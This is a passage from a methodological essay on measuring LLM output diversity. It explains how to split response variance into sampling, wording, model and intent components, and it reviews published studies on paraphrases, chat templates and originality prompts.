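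A small pilot run can still catch problems that nobody noticed when reading the prompts. Refusals, unreadable answers, responses that hit the length limit and large differences in median length are reasons to reread a prompt. The researcher removes the prompt if it left something out. Otherwise, if it meets the conditions, the researcher keeps it and can report the results with and without it.

A study should report the exact text sent to the model. Jiang and colleagues' paper gives its best-known prompt as "Write a metaphor about time", but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the released prompt file and the response data have "involving time" instead. Anyone who replicated the study from the printed prompt would have used a different wording. The report should also include the system prompt, the template, the model's identifier, the sampling settings, the date, and the rejected wordings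 with the reasons for rejecting them. It is also safer to run all the wordings over the same period in mixed order, so that a change in a provider's software doesn't affect only one wording.

Even a carefully screened set of prompts doesn't represent wordings in general. If one researcher writes ten nearly synonymous prompts and another looks for ten that differ as much as the conditions allow, the second will probably find a larger effect of wording in the same model. Neither has made a mistake, because each result describes only the set of prompts used. To make a claim about a wider population of prompts, a researcher has to define that population and sample from it by a procedure that doesn't depend on what she expects to find.

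One such population is the prompts users actually type, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. But Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, annotated 500 WildChat queries and found that many leave important constraints open. Two users who seem to ask the same thing may want different things, so a researcher would have to sort real prompts by question before treating any of them as paraphrases. A simpler option is to generate a population by rule. For example, combining five opening phrases, four levels of politeness and three sentence orders gives 60 wordings. Results from a random ten of these support a claim about all 60, but not about how users write.

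Hand-picked wordings are still informative if the researcher treats each as a separate case and reports its results individually. *Hidden Measurement Error* treats the choice of model and temperature this way because researchers usually pick those deliberately. An average over hand-picked wordings is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the five prompts in their main rephrasing experiment because they expected those prompts to raise diversity. The results show how prompts chosen this way can affect diversity, but they don't estimate the effect of a typical rewording.

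### Small changes to the question

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small test of wording because of the discrepancy between "about" and "involving". They collected 50 responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" from each of thirteen models and compared them with the same models' responses to the "about" version, 650 for each wording. Most measures barely changed. One clustering method found ten clusters under both wordings, and the number of dimensions needed to capture 90 percent of the variance differed by only two to four. The pooled effective rank was 3.4 to 4.6 higher under "involving" across two embedding models, but the diversity within each model did not change by that much. By comparison, the strongest request for originality in the same paper raised the pooled effective rank by an average of 76.5, though across twelve topics and fifteen models.

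Even these two prompts aren't perfect paraphrases. "Grief is a clock with no hands" is a metaphor involving time, but it is about grief, so the looser wording might explain the slightly wider pool of responses. Timing might also explain it, because the "involving" responses were collected later, after providers had retired two of the original fifteen models, and the remaining models could have changed in the meantime. Collecting new "about" responses at the same time would have shown whether timing mattered.

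The test also compared only the amount and shape of the spread in each pool, not whether the pools contained the same metaphors. Indirect evidence suggests that they largely did. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the "about" responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and in 90.2 percent of the "involving" responses they obtained from Jiang and colleagues. But the two collections have no models in common, so the difference could come from the models, the wording or both.

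Kirsten and colleagues made larger changes to the prompt but kept one part of the question fixed. They asked ten models for a well-known member of each of six professions, in the form of a name, a biography, a quotation, an article, a poem or a story, and collected 100 responses to each of the 36 prompts at temperature 1. A language model then extracted the name of the person each response was mainly about, which makes responses in different formats comparable. Comparing their embeddings would mostly show differences between the formats themselves, such as between poems and biographies.

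Ten responses from one model to the same prompt contained, on average, between 1.9 and 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Averages this low mean that the lack of variety can't be confined to one form of request. They don't show whether the names differed between forms, for example whether physicists in poems tend to be Einstein and physicists in stories tend to be Curie. Such a difference would be an across-format component.

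### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations laid out in a fixed template, with special markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether this template narrows the responses. They gave models the same instructions under four conditions:

- the full template, with the model's own markers and, for some models, a standard system message
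- a fake template, which kept the layout but replaced the markers with meaningless strings
- a minimal dialogue, with only the plain words "user" and "assistant"
- the bare instruction, with nothing around it

In their main comparison, Yun and colleagues tested the full template against the bare instruction on nine tasks and five small open models from 2023 and 2024. For each of six tasks, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts and computed the mean pairwise dissimilarity. For the other three, which asked for news, travel destinations and books, they collected 1,024 responses per task and measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles. They sampled all responses at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9.

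The bare instruction produced more varied responses than the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. On the three story tasks, mean pairwise dissimilarity averaged 0.44 across the five models with the bare instruction and 0.29 with the template. For Llama-3-8B, the entropy of recommended books rose from 1.49 with the template to 4.03 with the bare instruction. Yun and colleagues define this score as entropy divided by its maximum. That ratio can't exceed 1, so the published values are presumably plain entropies. If they were calculated with natural logarithms, the effective number of books rose from about 4 to 56.

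Yun and colleagues compared all four conditions for three models on three tasks. The minimal dialogue gave more variety than the full or fake template, but much less than the bare instruction. They concluded that the layout of a conversation narrows responses even without the special markers.

But the conditions differ in more than layout. The Qwen model's template includes a system message saying that the model is a helpful assistant, and the minimal and bare conditions omit it. A chat model also has less training on bare instructions, so it may continue the text instead of answering it, which would add unwanted variety. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on templated conversations and tested it with and without the template. Removing the template lowered the model's score from 39 to 24 percent on school mathematics and from 31 to 16 percent on a test of following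 instructions, but raised it from 16 to 30 percent on a coding test.

They also fine-tuned the same model on instructions without any template, so that bare prompts matched its training. This run helps separate the effect of the template from the effect of a mismatch with training. The table gives mean pairwise dissimilarity for the three combinations.

| Task | Trained and prompted with template | Trained with template, bare prompt | Trained and prompted without template |
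|---|---|---|---|
| sentences from given concepts (CommonGen) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| explanatory questions (ELI5) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| stories from a premise (WritingPrompts) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| short everyday stories (ROCStory) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| story endings (Story Cloze) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

On the first four tasks, most or all of the extra variety remains when the model has been trained on bare instructions, so the template itself seems to matter. On the last two, most of it disappears, which suggests that much of the gain there came from the unfamiliar kind of prompt. The results come from single training runs of one small model, so the pattern is only suggestive.

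Another condition, in which the software picked at random from five chat-style templates, comes closer to measuring an across-format component. If different templates led to different answers, mixing them should have increased the spread. On the three story tasks, dissimilarity was 0.43, 0.37 and 0.38, almost the same as with a single template, and on the other three text tasks it was lower than with a single template. Which chat template is used therefore seems to matter much less than whether one is used at all. The comparison may be confounded, though, because the mixed-template condition scored 53 percent on the instruction-following test and the single-template condition scored 31 percent, which suggests that the two used separately trained models.

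Users of commercial chat services can't normally remove the template, because the provider adds it. A researcher running an open model can, and may accidentally do so by sending plain text to software that expects a formatted conversation. For a study of paraphrases, the safest choice is to use each model's own template throughout and record it.

### Requests for originality

In their main rephrasing experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues started with the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic and added five alternatives. One inserted the word "creative". Another asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés, and a third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The "poet persona" prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The last told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. At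 least the last four are requests for originality rather than paraphrases, because an answer that suits the original prompt may not suit them.

They ran all six prompts on twelve topics and fifteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with 50 responses per combination. The poet persona had the largest effect within models and in the pool:

| Average over twelve topics | Plain prompt | Poet persona |
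|---|---|---|
| effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| effective rank of the models' average responses | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| effective rank of all responses pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| mean pairwise dissimilarity of all responses pooled | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 (not a significant rise) |

Pooled effective rank rose by 175 percent, but mean pairwise dissimilarity, which measures how far apart the responses are, rose by only 30 percent in the same pool. Of the five alternative prompts, the one that asked the model to avoid the usual metaphor raised dissimilarity the least, by about 10 percent.

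Asking for originality made each model's responses more varied, but the models' average responses stayed about as close to one another. The mean dissimilarity between those averages was about 0.18 with the plain prompt. The unexpected-domain prompt raised it by 4 percent, and the other four lowered it by 3 to 12 percent. A user who asks for something startling will probably get a less predictable metaphor, but switching to another company's model won't necessarily add more variety than it would with the plain prompt.

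Response length doesn't seem to explain the gains. The poet persona made responses about 26 percent shorter, which alone could make them look more varied. But the unexpected-domain prompt tripled the length and still increased both within-model and pooled dissimilarity.

It is less clear whether the models produced more ideas or only more varied sentences. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort responses by core idea for the plain prompt, the poet persona and the prompt to avoid the usual metaphor. Each of two rounds used 100 responses per topic and prompt. Among the responses the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent under the plain prompt to 34 or 35 percent under the other two. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 under both alternatives, but not consistently enough across topics to rule out chance.

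That result is weaker evidence against new ideas than it looks, because an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 responses expressed it. If 60 responses compared time to a river and the other 40 each used a different new image, the procedure would record one idea and 40 unclassifiable responses. In the experiment, the unclassifiable share rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish many small new ideas from one-off variation. They also didn't measure whether the metaphors were good. For comparison, they cite the NoveltyBench study's finding that a system prompt asking for novelty had only a marginal effect, according to that study's classifier.

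Asking a model for variety can make its responses less varied. Yun and colleagues told a small Llama model to be creative while keeping its chat template, and diversity rose on eight of the nine tasks. Mean dissimilarity rose from 0.16 to 0.26 on explanatory questions, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 on stories from a premise. On the ninth task, book recommendations, entropy fell from 2.15 to 0.95 because the model concentrated on fewer titles.

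Kirsten and colleagues tried asking for alternatives more directly. One method started a new conversation each time with a list of names to avoid, another asked "Can you suggest a different person?" after each answer, and a third asked for ten responses at once. With ten responses per prompt, each method found more valid names than plain resampling did for every model tested. The first two methods gained a median of 85 and 83 names in total across the prompts, compared with 51 for the single request. In the repeated prompting, however, 22 percent of rounds added no new valid name, mostly because the model repeated someone on the list, and 71 percent of the names from one small model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

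Responses collected in these ways don't form a cell, because the tenth answer depends on the previous nine, or on a list made from them, and the model tends to avoid repeats. A count of different names shows how many a persistent user can obtain, but it doesn't estimate within-prompt spread.

### Which changes matter most

Yun and colleagues' test of a small Llama model is the only one here that compares a format change with a request for variety. On the three story tasks, asking for creativity increased variety by only 9 to 18 percent as much as removing the template did. The figure was 69 percent on explanatory questions and nearly 100 percent on writing sentences from given concepts. For the choice of books, removing the template increased variety, but asking for creativity reduced it. These results don't support a general ranking of the two changes, and some of the variety gained by removing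 the template may be unwanted text.

The larger effects in the two papers are hard to compare. Removing the template raised mean dissimilarity on stories by about half, while the poet persona raised it on metaphors by 30 percent. The studies used different embedding models, and one figure is for responses from single models, while the other is for responses pooled from fifteen. Most of Schaeffer and colleagues' models are also newer than those of Yun and colleagues, and the template effect may differ in size in the newer models.

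Both changes can clearly alter measured spread a great deal. The one small rewording that nearly preserved the question altered it very little, but that evidence covers only one topic and one pair of prompts. Estimating the across-wording component requires comparing responses to true paraphrases of the same question, and none of these experiments does that.

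## Splitting the total into sampling and wording

The missing calculation compares how much responses vary across paraphrases of a question with how much they vary when the same paraphrase is repeated. It uses the *law of total variance*, an identity that applies to scores and, with small changes, to texts and categories.

Suppose a model estimates how many minutes it takes to walk across a town. It answers 40 or 60 equally often under one wording, and 60 or 80 equally often under another. The variance within each wording is 100. The two averages, 50 and 70, also have a variance of 100, and the variance of the whole pool is 200. For any numerical response $Y$ and wording $P$,

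$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid P)]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid P])}_{\text{wording}}$$

The sampling term is the average variance among repeated responses to one wording. The wording term is the variance of the wordings' true averages. The identity holds for distributions of any shape, but a researcher has to estimate each true average from a few responses, and these estimates differ by chance even if the wording has no effect. Removing that chance variation is most of the practical difficulty.

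### Scores from several models

For studies with several models, Haase and colleagues write the score of model $m$ on run $r$ of prompt $p$ as

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The model term $\alpha_m$ is the distance of model $m$'s average from $\mu$, and the wording term $\beta_p$ is the distance of prompt $p$'s average from $\mu$. The residual $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the distance of one run from the true average of its cell, so its variance measures sampling alone.

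The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ covers wording effects that differ between models. Suppose model X averages 4 on one wording and 2 on another, while model Y averages 2 and 4. Both models average 3, and so do both wordings, so the model and wording terms are all zero. Yet each model's score changes by two points when the wording changes, and all of that variance belongs to the interaction. If the researcher leaves the interaction out, most of this variance ends up in the residual, where it looks like sampling noise.

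For this reason, the across-wording component of a single model is the wording variance plus the interaction variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats the choice of model the same way. Fixing the model removes its constant effect on the score, but its interactions with items and prompts still vary across the sample and remain in the total. The paper assumes that the random effects are independent, so their variances add. It also assumes that no interaction involves more than two factors.

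Haase and colleagues estimate the variances by restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method that looks for the variances that best explain the data while allowing for the averages being estimates too. When every cell has the same number of responses, simple arithmetic usually gives the same result, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares scores that several models gave to the same texts, relies on this. For one model with $n$ responses to each wording, the estimate is

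$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = s^2_{\text{means}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{n}$$

where $s^2_{\text{means}}$ is the variance of the observed wording averages and $s^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance inside a cell. The subtraction removes the variation that the averages would show by chance.

### Texts as embeddings

The same split works for whole texts if the embeddings have length 1. For two such embeddings $x$ and $y$,

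$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2(1 - x\cdot y)$$

so one minus the cosine similarity is half the squared distance. The variance of any quantity is also half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Mean pairwise dissimilarity is therefore the variance of the embeddings, summed over all their dimensions. Ecologists use the same relation. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) states that Rao's quadratic entropy is twice the variance of species' traits when the distance between species is squared. With cosine dissimilarity the factor of two disappears, because the distance is already halved.

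Let $W$ be the mean dissimilarity between two separate responses to the same wording, and $C$ the mean dissimilarity between responses to two different wordings of the same question. If $\mu_k$ is the true average embedding under wording $k$, two independent responses to that wording have an expected cosine of $\mu_k \cdot \mu_k$, and responses to wordings $k$ and $l$ have an expected cosine of $\mu_k \cdot \mu_l$. Subtracting and averaging over all pairs of different wordings gives

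$$C - W = \operatorname*{avg}_{k \neq l}\ \tfrac12\|\mu_k - \mu_l\|^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the wordings' average embeddings, so $C - W$ is the across-wording component. If $W = 0.20$ and $C = 0.26$, the component is 0.06, or 23 percent of $C$.

The weekend-city models introduced at the start give the expected extremes. Model A picks among four cities under every wording, so $W$ and $C$ are both 0.75 and the component is 0. Model B has a fixed city for each wording, so $W$ is 0, $C$ is 1 and the component is 1. Both models have a pooled spread of 0.75. Model B's is below $C$ because a quarter of the pairs in a pool of four wordings come from the same wording, and that fraction shrinks as a study adds wordings. Dividing the component by $C$ rather than the pooled spread therefore makes studies with different numbers of wordings easier to compare.

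A common shortcut is to average the embeddings in each cell and compute the variance of these averages, called centroids. With $n$ responses per wording, this plug-in estimate is too high by $W/n$ on average. The table shows the result for the running example.

| | True value | Plug-in, 5 responses per wording |
|---|---|---|
| within wordings | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| across wordings | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| total | 0.26 | 0.26 |
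| across-wording share | 23% | 38% |

The plug-in method has moved 0.04 of sampling noise from the sampling row to the wording row. The total is still right, so checking that the parts add up won't reveal the mistake. If wording had no effect, the plug-in estimate of its share would average $1/n$, which is 20 percent with five responses and 10 percent with ten.

Computing $C - W$ directly avoids the problem because both averages use only pairs of separately drawn responses. It gives the same answer as subtracting $W/n$ from the variance of the centroids, here $0.10 - 0.04$. If the true component is near zero, the estimate will sometimes be negative by chance. These negative values should be kept when averaging over many questions, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upward.

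The component measures only changes in the average embedding. If two wordings each give responses at a different pair of opposite points around the same centre, their averages coincide and $C$ equals $W$, although the wordings have no response in common. City names with a distance of 0 or 1 don't have this problem, because their average embedding contains every city's share of the responses. The derivation also requires a squared straight-line distance, up to a constant. If the distance is instead a language model's rating of how different two texts are, $C$ can fall below $W$ even with unlimited data, and the difference between them is no longer a variance.

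### Categories

For answers that fall into categories, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, replace variance with entropy, because any numbers assigned to categories such as travel destinations would be arbitrary. The split for one question is

$$\underbrace{H(\text{answer})}_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{H(\text{answer} \mid \text{wording})}_{\text{average within wordings}} + \underbrace{I(\text{wording};\text{answer})}_{\text{across wordings}}$$

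The last term is the *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Model A has a pooled entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, and the same entropy within each wording, so its mutual information is zero. Model B has the same pooled entropy but zero entropy within each wording, so its mutual information is 1.39 nats.

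This version also turns sampling noise into a wording effect. With $S$ possible answers, the shortfall in plug-in entropy described earlier is about $(S-1)/2n$ in a cell of $n$ responses, but only about $(S-1)/2Kn$ in the pool of $K$ cells. When the researcher subtracts one from the other, the larger error dominates, and the mutual information is too high by

$$\frac{S-1}{2n} - \frac{S-1}{2Kn} = \frac{(S-1)(K-1)}{2Kn}$$

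With four answers, five wordings and ten responses per wording, the formula gives $3 \times 4 / 100 = 0.12$ nats of spurious wording effect. If the four answers are equally common, that is about 9 percent of the total entropy. This approximation works best when every possible answer has several chances to appear in each cell, and it can be far off when there are many rare answers.

Kunievsky and Evans apply the entropy split to credit decisions. For each imaginary loan applicant, they use 10 wordings, sample 25 responses to each, and calculate uncorrected plug-in entropies. One task asks for a risk rating from 1 to 5. If all five ratings were plausible for every applicant, the formula would give a spurious wording effect of about 0.07 nats. The spurious effect would be smaller if most applicants could get only two or three ratings, and it would be at most about 0.02 nats for the yes-or-no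 approval task. These errors are modest, but they matter when the reported wording effect is small.

A researcher can also apply $C - W$ to categories, such as the city names above. This estimate has no small-sample bias, so it is safer with ten responses per cell.

### Why one response per wording is not enough

With one response per wording, a researcher can compute $C$ but not $W$, which requires at least two responses to the same wording. A $C$ of 0.26 could equally be 0.20 from sampling and 0.06 from wording, all from sampling, or all from wording. Adding more wordings makes the estimate of $C$ more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from each source.

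With a single run per cell, the statistical model also cannot separate the interaction from the residual, because each takes one value per cell and the data contain only their sum. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, each model contributes one score per text, so the residual combines differences in how the models score a given text with any run-to-run noise.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how benchmark scores change under rewording, derives a three-part split into item difficulty, prompt effect, and variation between runs. Its main analysis has only two parts because it doesn't use repeated runs, so the prompt effect includes the variation between runs. The paper therefore describes its prompt component as an upper bound.

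Repeating only one of the wordings doesn't fully solve the problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* measures sampling noise with ten runs of its standard prompt only, so its estimate misses any extra noise that other wordings produce. The paper compares wordings at temperature zero, so its figures for sampling and wording come from different sampling settings and are not parts of one total. Both figures are also standard deviations, which don't add even in a proper split. For example, a standard deviation of 3 from sampling and 4 from wording gives a total of 5.

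The main exception is a question with a fixed list of short answers, put to a model whose software reports probabilities. A single run can then give the probability of every answer, so the researcher can compute the split without repeated sampling.

### Checks on the result

Even an unbiased estimate of the wording component is sometimes large by chance. To check whether chance explains a large estimate, the researcher can randomly shuffle the wording labels among the responses to a question and recompute the component. The shuffled groups are random draws from the same pool, so any remaining component is due to chance. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often chance alone gives a component as large as the observed one. She should shuffle labels only within one question and one model, because mixing them across questions would compare wording effects with differences between topics.

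Shuffling also reveals plug-in bias. The shuffled values average zero for $C - W$, but well above zero for the variance of centroids or for mutual information. Subtracting that average as a correction removes too much when wording has a real effect, because each shuffled cell mixes all the wordings and so its responses vary more than those in a real cell. In the running example, with five responses per cell, the shuffled centroids have a variance of about 0.05, while noise adds only 0.04 to the variance of the real centroids. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.10 would give 0.05 instead of the true 0.06. The shuffle is therefore better for testing whether wording has an effect than for measuring the effect's size.

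A confidence interval depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. Haase and colleagues compute theirs with the bootstrap, redrawing responses many times, with replacement, within each combination of model and prompt. They get an interval of only 35.8 to 37.1 percent for the prompts' share of the variance in originality. That shows how precisely they measured the effect of their own ten prompts, but ten other prompts could give a share far outside the interval.

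To get an interval that generalises to other wordings, the researcher has to redraw whole wordings with all their responses. If a redrawn sample contains the same wording twice, pairs between the two copies must not count towards $C$. Otherwise, responses to identical prompts will make the across-wording component look too small. With only four or five wordings, the interval is unreliable, and it is more informative to show how the result changes when each wording is left out in turn. Schaeffer and colleagues do this with models, leaving out one of their fifteen at a time.

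A claim about questions in general requires resampling whole questions. The researcher can do this easily by computing $C - W$ for each question and then resampling those values, which already contain the noise from each question's wordings and responses. With three questions, there are only three values to resample, even if the researcher has collected fifty thousand responses.

### From wordings to models

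The same arithmetic separates variety within models from variety between them. Ecologists call the average diversity within a site, such as a plot of forest, *alpha* diversity. *Beta* is the diversity between sites, and *gamma* is the diversity of all the sites pooled. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow these terms, treating models as sites and responses as trees. If alpha and beta are both low, each model repeats itself and different models give similar responses, which is the hivemind claim. If alpha is high and beta is low, each model gives varied responses, but the range of responses is similar across models.

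When both models and wordings vary, four averages are enough to calculate every term in Haase and colleagues' equation for embeddings. The figures below are invented, but the first two match those in the running example.

| Two responses from | Mean dissimilarity |
|---|---|
| same model, same wording | 0.20 |
| same model, different wordings | 0.26 |
| different models, same wording | 0.34 |
| different models, different wordings | 0.37 |

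Sampling accounts for the 0.20 in the first row. The model component is the last row minus the second, $0.37 - 0.26 = 0.11$, because those two rows differ only in whether the model changes. The wording component that all models share is $0.37 - 0.34 = 0.03$. The interaction is the remainder, $0.37 - 0.20 - 0.11 - 0.03 = 0.03$. The single model's wording component of 0.06 therefore includes 0.03 from a shift that all models share and 0.03 from a shift that differs between models.

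Mean pairwise dissimilarity adds up in this way only if the centroids keep their original length. Schaeffer and colleagues show that alpha plus beta then equals gamma exactly, given equal numbers of responses, but their charts use centroids rescaled to length 1. For the plain metaphor prompt, alpha is 0.191 and the charted beta is 0.184. Their sum, 0.375, exceeds the gamma of 0.341 because of the rescaling. When responses point in different directions, their average is shorter than 1, here about 0.9, and rescaling it to length 1 increases the squared distances between centroids by roughly a quarter. Without rescaling, beta is $0.341 - 0.191 = 0.150$.

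The rescaled version describes how closely the models' typical responses agree in direction, regardless of how varied each model is. This is a reasonable measure, but it isn't a share of the pooled spread. Anyone adding published alpha and beta values needs to know which version the paper used.

### When the parts add and when they multiply

Variances and entropies add. Effective numbers multiply, because they are exponentials of entropies and the exponential of a sum is a product:

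$$e^{H_{\text{pooled}}} = e^{H_{\text{within}}} \times e^{I}$$

In ecologists' terms, gamma is then alpha times beta, where beta is the effective number of distinct groups. Beta is 1 if all the wordings have the same answers and equals the number of wordings if they have no answers in common. Model A's pooled effective number is $4 = 4 \times 1$, and Model B's is $4 = 1 \times 4$. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, also uses conditional entropy and mutual information to describe communities made up of smaller ones.

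The additive and multiplicative forms can give very different impressions of how much wording matters. Suppose each of two wordings produces 20 equally common cities, and the two lists don't overlap. Two responses to the same wording differ 95 percent of the time, and responses to different wordings always differ. The additive component is therefore only 0.05, or 5 percent of $C$, even though the wordings share no answers. It is small because pairwise dissimilarity can't exceed 1 and is already 0.95 within each wording. The multiplicative form gives $40 = 20 \times 2$, where 40 is the total number of cities, 20 is the number per wording, and 2 is the number of fully distinct wordings.

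Pairwise comparison also misses some patterns of overlap. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) illustrates this with industries that employ overlapping sets of occupations. The table applies the paper's three patterns to three wordings, each producing three cities equally often.

| Cities in common | Pooled effective number | Effective number of distinct wordings | $C - W$ |
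|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| one city, shared by all three wordings | 6.24 | 2.08 | 0.22 |
| a different city for each pair of wordings | 5.67 | 1.89 | 0.22 |

In the last two rows, any two wordings share one city, so $C - W$ is the same. But the pool has seven cities in one row and six in the other, and only the entropy-based figure reflects this difference.

Pairwise dissimilarity can also be converted to an effective number, which *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) describes as the number of equally common, wholly different answers that would have the same average dissimilarity. For a dissimilarity $Q$ between 0 and 1, the effective number is $1/(1-Q)$. In the running example, $W = 0.20$ becomes 1.25 and $C = 0.26$ becomes 1.35, so changing the wording multiplies the effective number by 1.08. The same data could therefore be reported as wording accounting for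 23 percent of the spread or as wording adding 8 percent more variety.

For some measures, the values within and between groups neither add nor multiply to the total. For the plain metaphor prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues' effective ranks within and between models sum to 23.9 and multiply to 113, while the pooled value is 43.7. When the variation within models and the variation between them lie in different directions, the pooled variation includes directions that neither has alone. Effective rank can still describe each level, but a researcher can't use it to calculate what share of the total comes from wording.

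Ecologists don't agree on how to partition diversity. Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014) explain in *How to partition diversity* that supporters of the multiplicative form want alpha and beta to be independent, so that sites with different internal diversity can be compared fairly. They accept that aim but reject the further demand that alpha and beta together determine gamma. They think it is more important to give each site its own values, which show which sites are unusual and which are redundant.

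That advice also works well for wordings. Suppose nine wordings always give Lisbon and a tenth always gives Prague. The overall component is 0.20, which could be mistaken for moderate sensitivity across all ten wordings. Separate values for each wording would show that the tenth differs from all the others, while each of the other nine differs only from the tenth. A researcher who sees these values will reread the tenth prompt before concluding anything about the model. For the overall split, an additive share based on $C - W$ seems the best default, because it works for texts and needs few responses per cell. The multiplicative form is better when the answers fall into clear categories, each cell has many responses, and the aim is to find out how far the wordings' answers overlap.

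### Users who want different things

Prompts from real users differ in what they ask as well as in how they ask it. If one user wants a cheap city and another wants a warm one, different answers are a sign that the model is working. Kunievsky and Evans therefore split the variance of a response $v$ into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[v \mid I])}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(E[v \mid p] \mid I)]}_{\text{articulation}} + \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid p)]}_{\text{residual}}$$

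Here $I$ is the user's intent and $p$ is the prompt that expresses it. The articulation part is the across-wording component, averaged over intents, and the residual is the within-prompt variance. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that sum to 1. A model that understands its users should have a large intent share and a small articulation share. The ideal size of the residual depends on the task, since a request for a random joke should produce varied responses.

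With embeddings, the question component is $D - C$, where $D$ is the mean dissimilarity between responses to different questions. If $D$ is 0.76 in the running example, the question accounts for 0.50, wording for 0.06 and sampling for 0.20. Wording's share falls from 23 to 8 percent, even though the model is just as sensitive to rewording. A study can therefore make a model look insensitive to wording just by including very different questions. Kunievsky and Evans limit this effect by comparing requests with the same structure that differ only in a key detail, such as a person's income. Reporting the components alongside the shares is still worthwhile.

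They tested five open models from the Llama and Gemma families on estimation tasks in areas such as transport and personal finance. Each task had twelve intents and ten paraphrases, and they requested 25 responses to every combination, which came to about 1.8 million in all. They used analysis of variance to reduce the small-sample error. Individual tasks show how much the split can vary:

| Model and task | Intent | Articulation | Residual |
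|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, bicycles crossing a bridge | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Llama 70B, daily waiting times | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 27B, hours spent coordinating events | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

In the last task, some paraphrases of the same question led to answers around 40 hours a month and others to around 60 to 80. Overall, intent explained about 20 percent of the variance for the two smallest models and about 50 percent for the larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to articulation.

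Kunievsky and Evans also report intent as a fraction of intent plus articulation, and the two smallest models score higher on this ratio than the larger ones. The ratio leaves out variation from run to run, which is so large in the smallest models that neither intent nor wording explains much of the total. Their higher scores therefore don't show that they respond better to what users mean. To account for the omitted variation, Kunievsky and Evans combine the ratio with the intent share in an index, on which the larger models do better.

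The split is accurate only if the paraphrases keep the meaning of the original prompt. Kunievsky and Evans produced theirs by translating each prompt through several languages and back into English, then used GPT-4.1 to remove any that had changed meaning. Two people checked 200 of the results, and at least one of them thought the intent had changed in 25. If a change in meaning affects the responses, that effect is counted as sensitivity to articulation. Kunievsky and Evans argue that this is unlikely to explain differences between models, since all five received the same prompts. But a model that follows meaning closely will react more to such changes, so some of the larger models' extra sensitivity to articulation may be a correct response to prompts whose meaning had changed.

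## What published decompositions found

Wording accounts for 4 to 69 percent of the variance in the tasks listed above from Kunievsky and Evans. Estimates from other published decompositions vary just as widely. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted as a different prompt, what it scored and how it set the temperature.

### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues collected their plastic-bottle responses, described earlier, in December 2025, using ten prompts and each provider's default settings. The variance in originality and in the number of ideas split as follows, with the interaction for the number of ideas calculated here as the remainder:

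| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| repeated runs within a cell | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Haase and colleagues conclude that prompts affect originality about as much as the choice of model does. That is true of their ten prompts, but only five of these are a baseline and minor variations on it. The other five use different prompting strategies: an example answer, a list of fields to draw ideas from, a warning against generic ideas, step-by-step reasoning and a persona ("You are the most creative person on the planet"). Average originality was between 3.81 and 3.89 for the persona, the warning and the list of fields, and between 3.46 and 3.63 for the other seven prompts. Most of the prompt effect therefore comes from three requests for originality, so the 36 percent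 doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase.

The paper gives the average and standard deviation of every cell, so anyone can repeat the split with only the baseline and the four minor variations. The result is rough because the published figures have two decimals. The prompts' share of the variance falls from 36 to about 10 percent, and the interaction's falls to 6. The models' share rises to about 67 percent and sampling's to 18. Sampling noise is slightly lower for these five prompts, but its share rises because the total variance is half as large.

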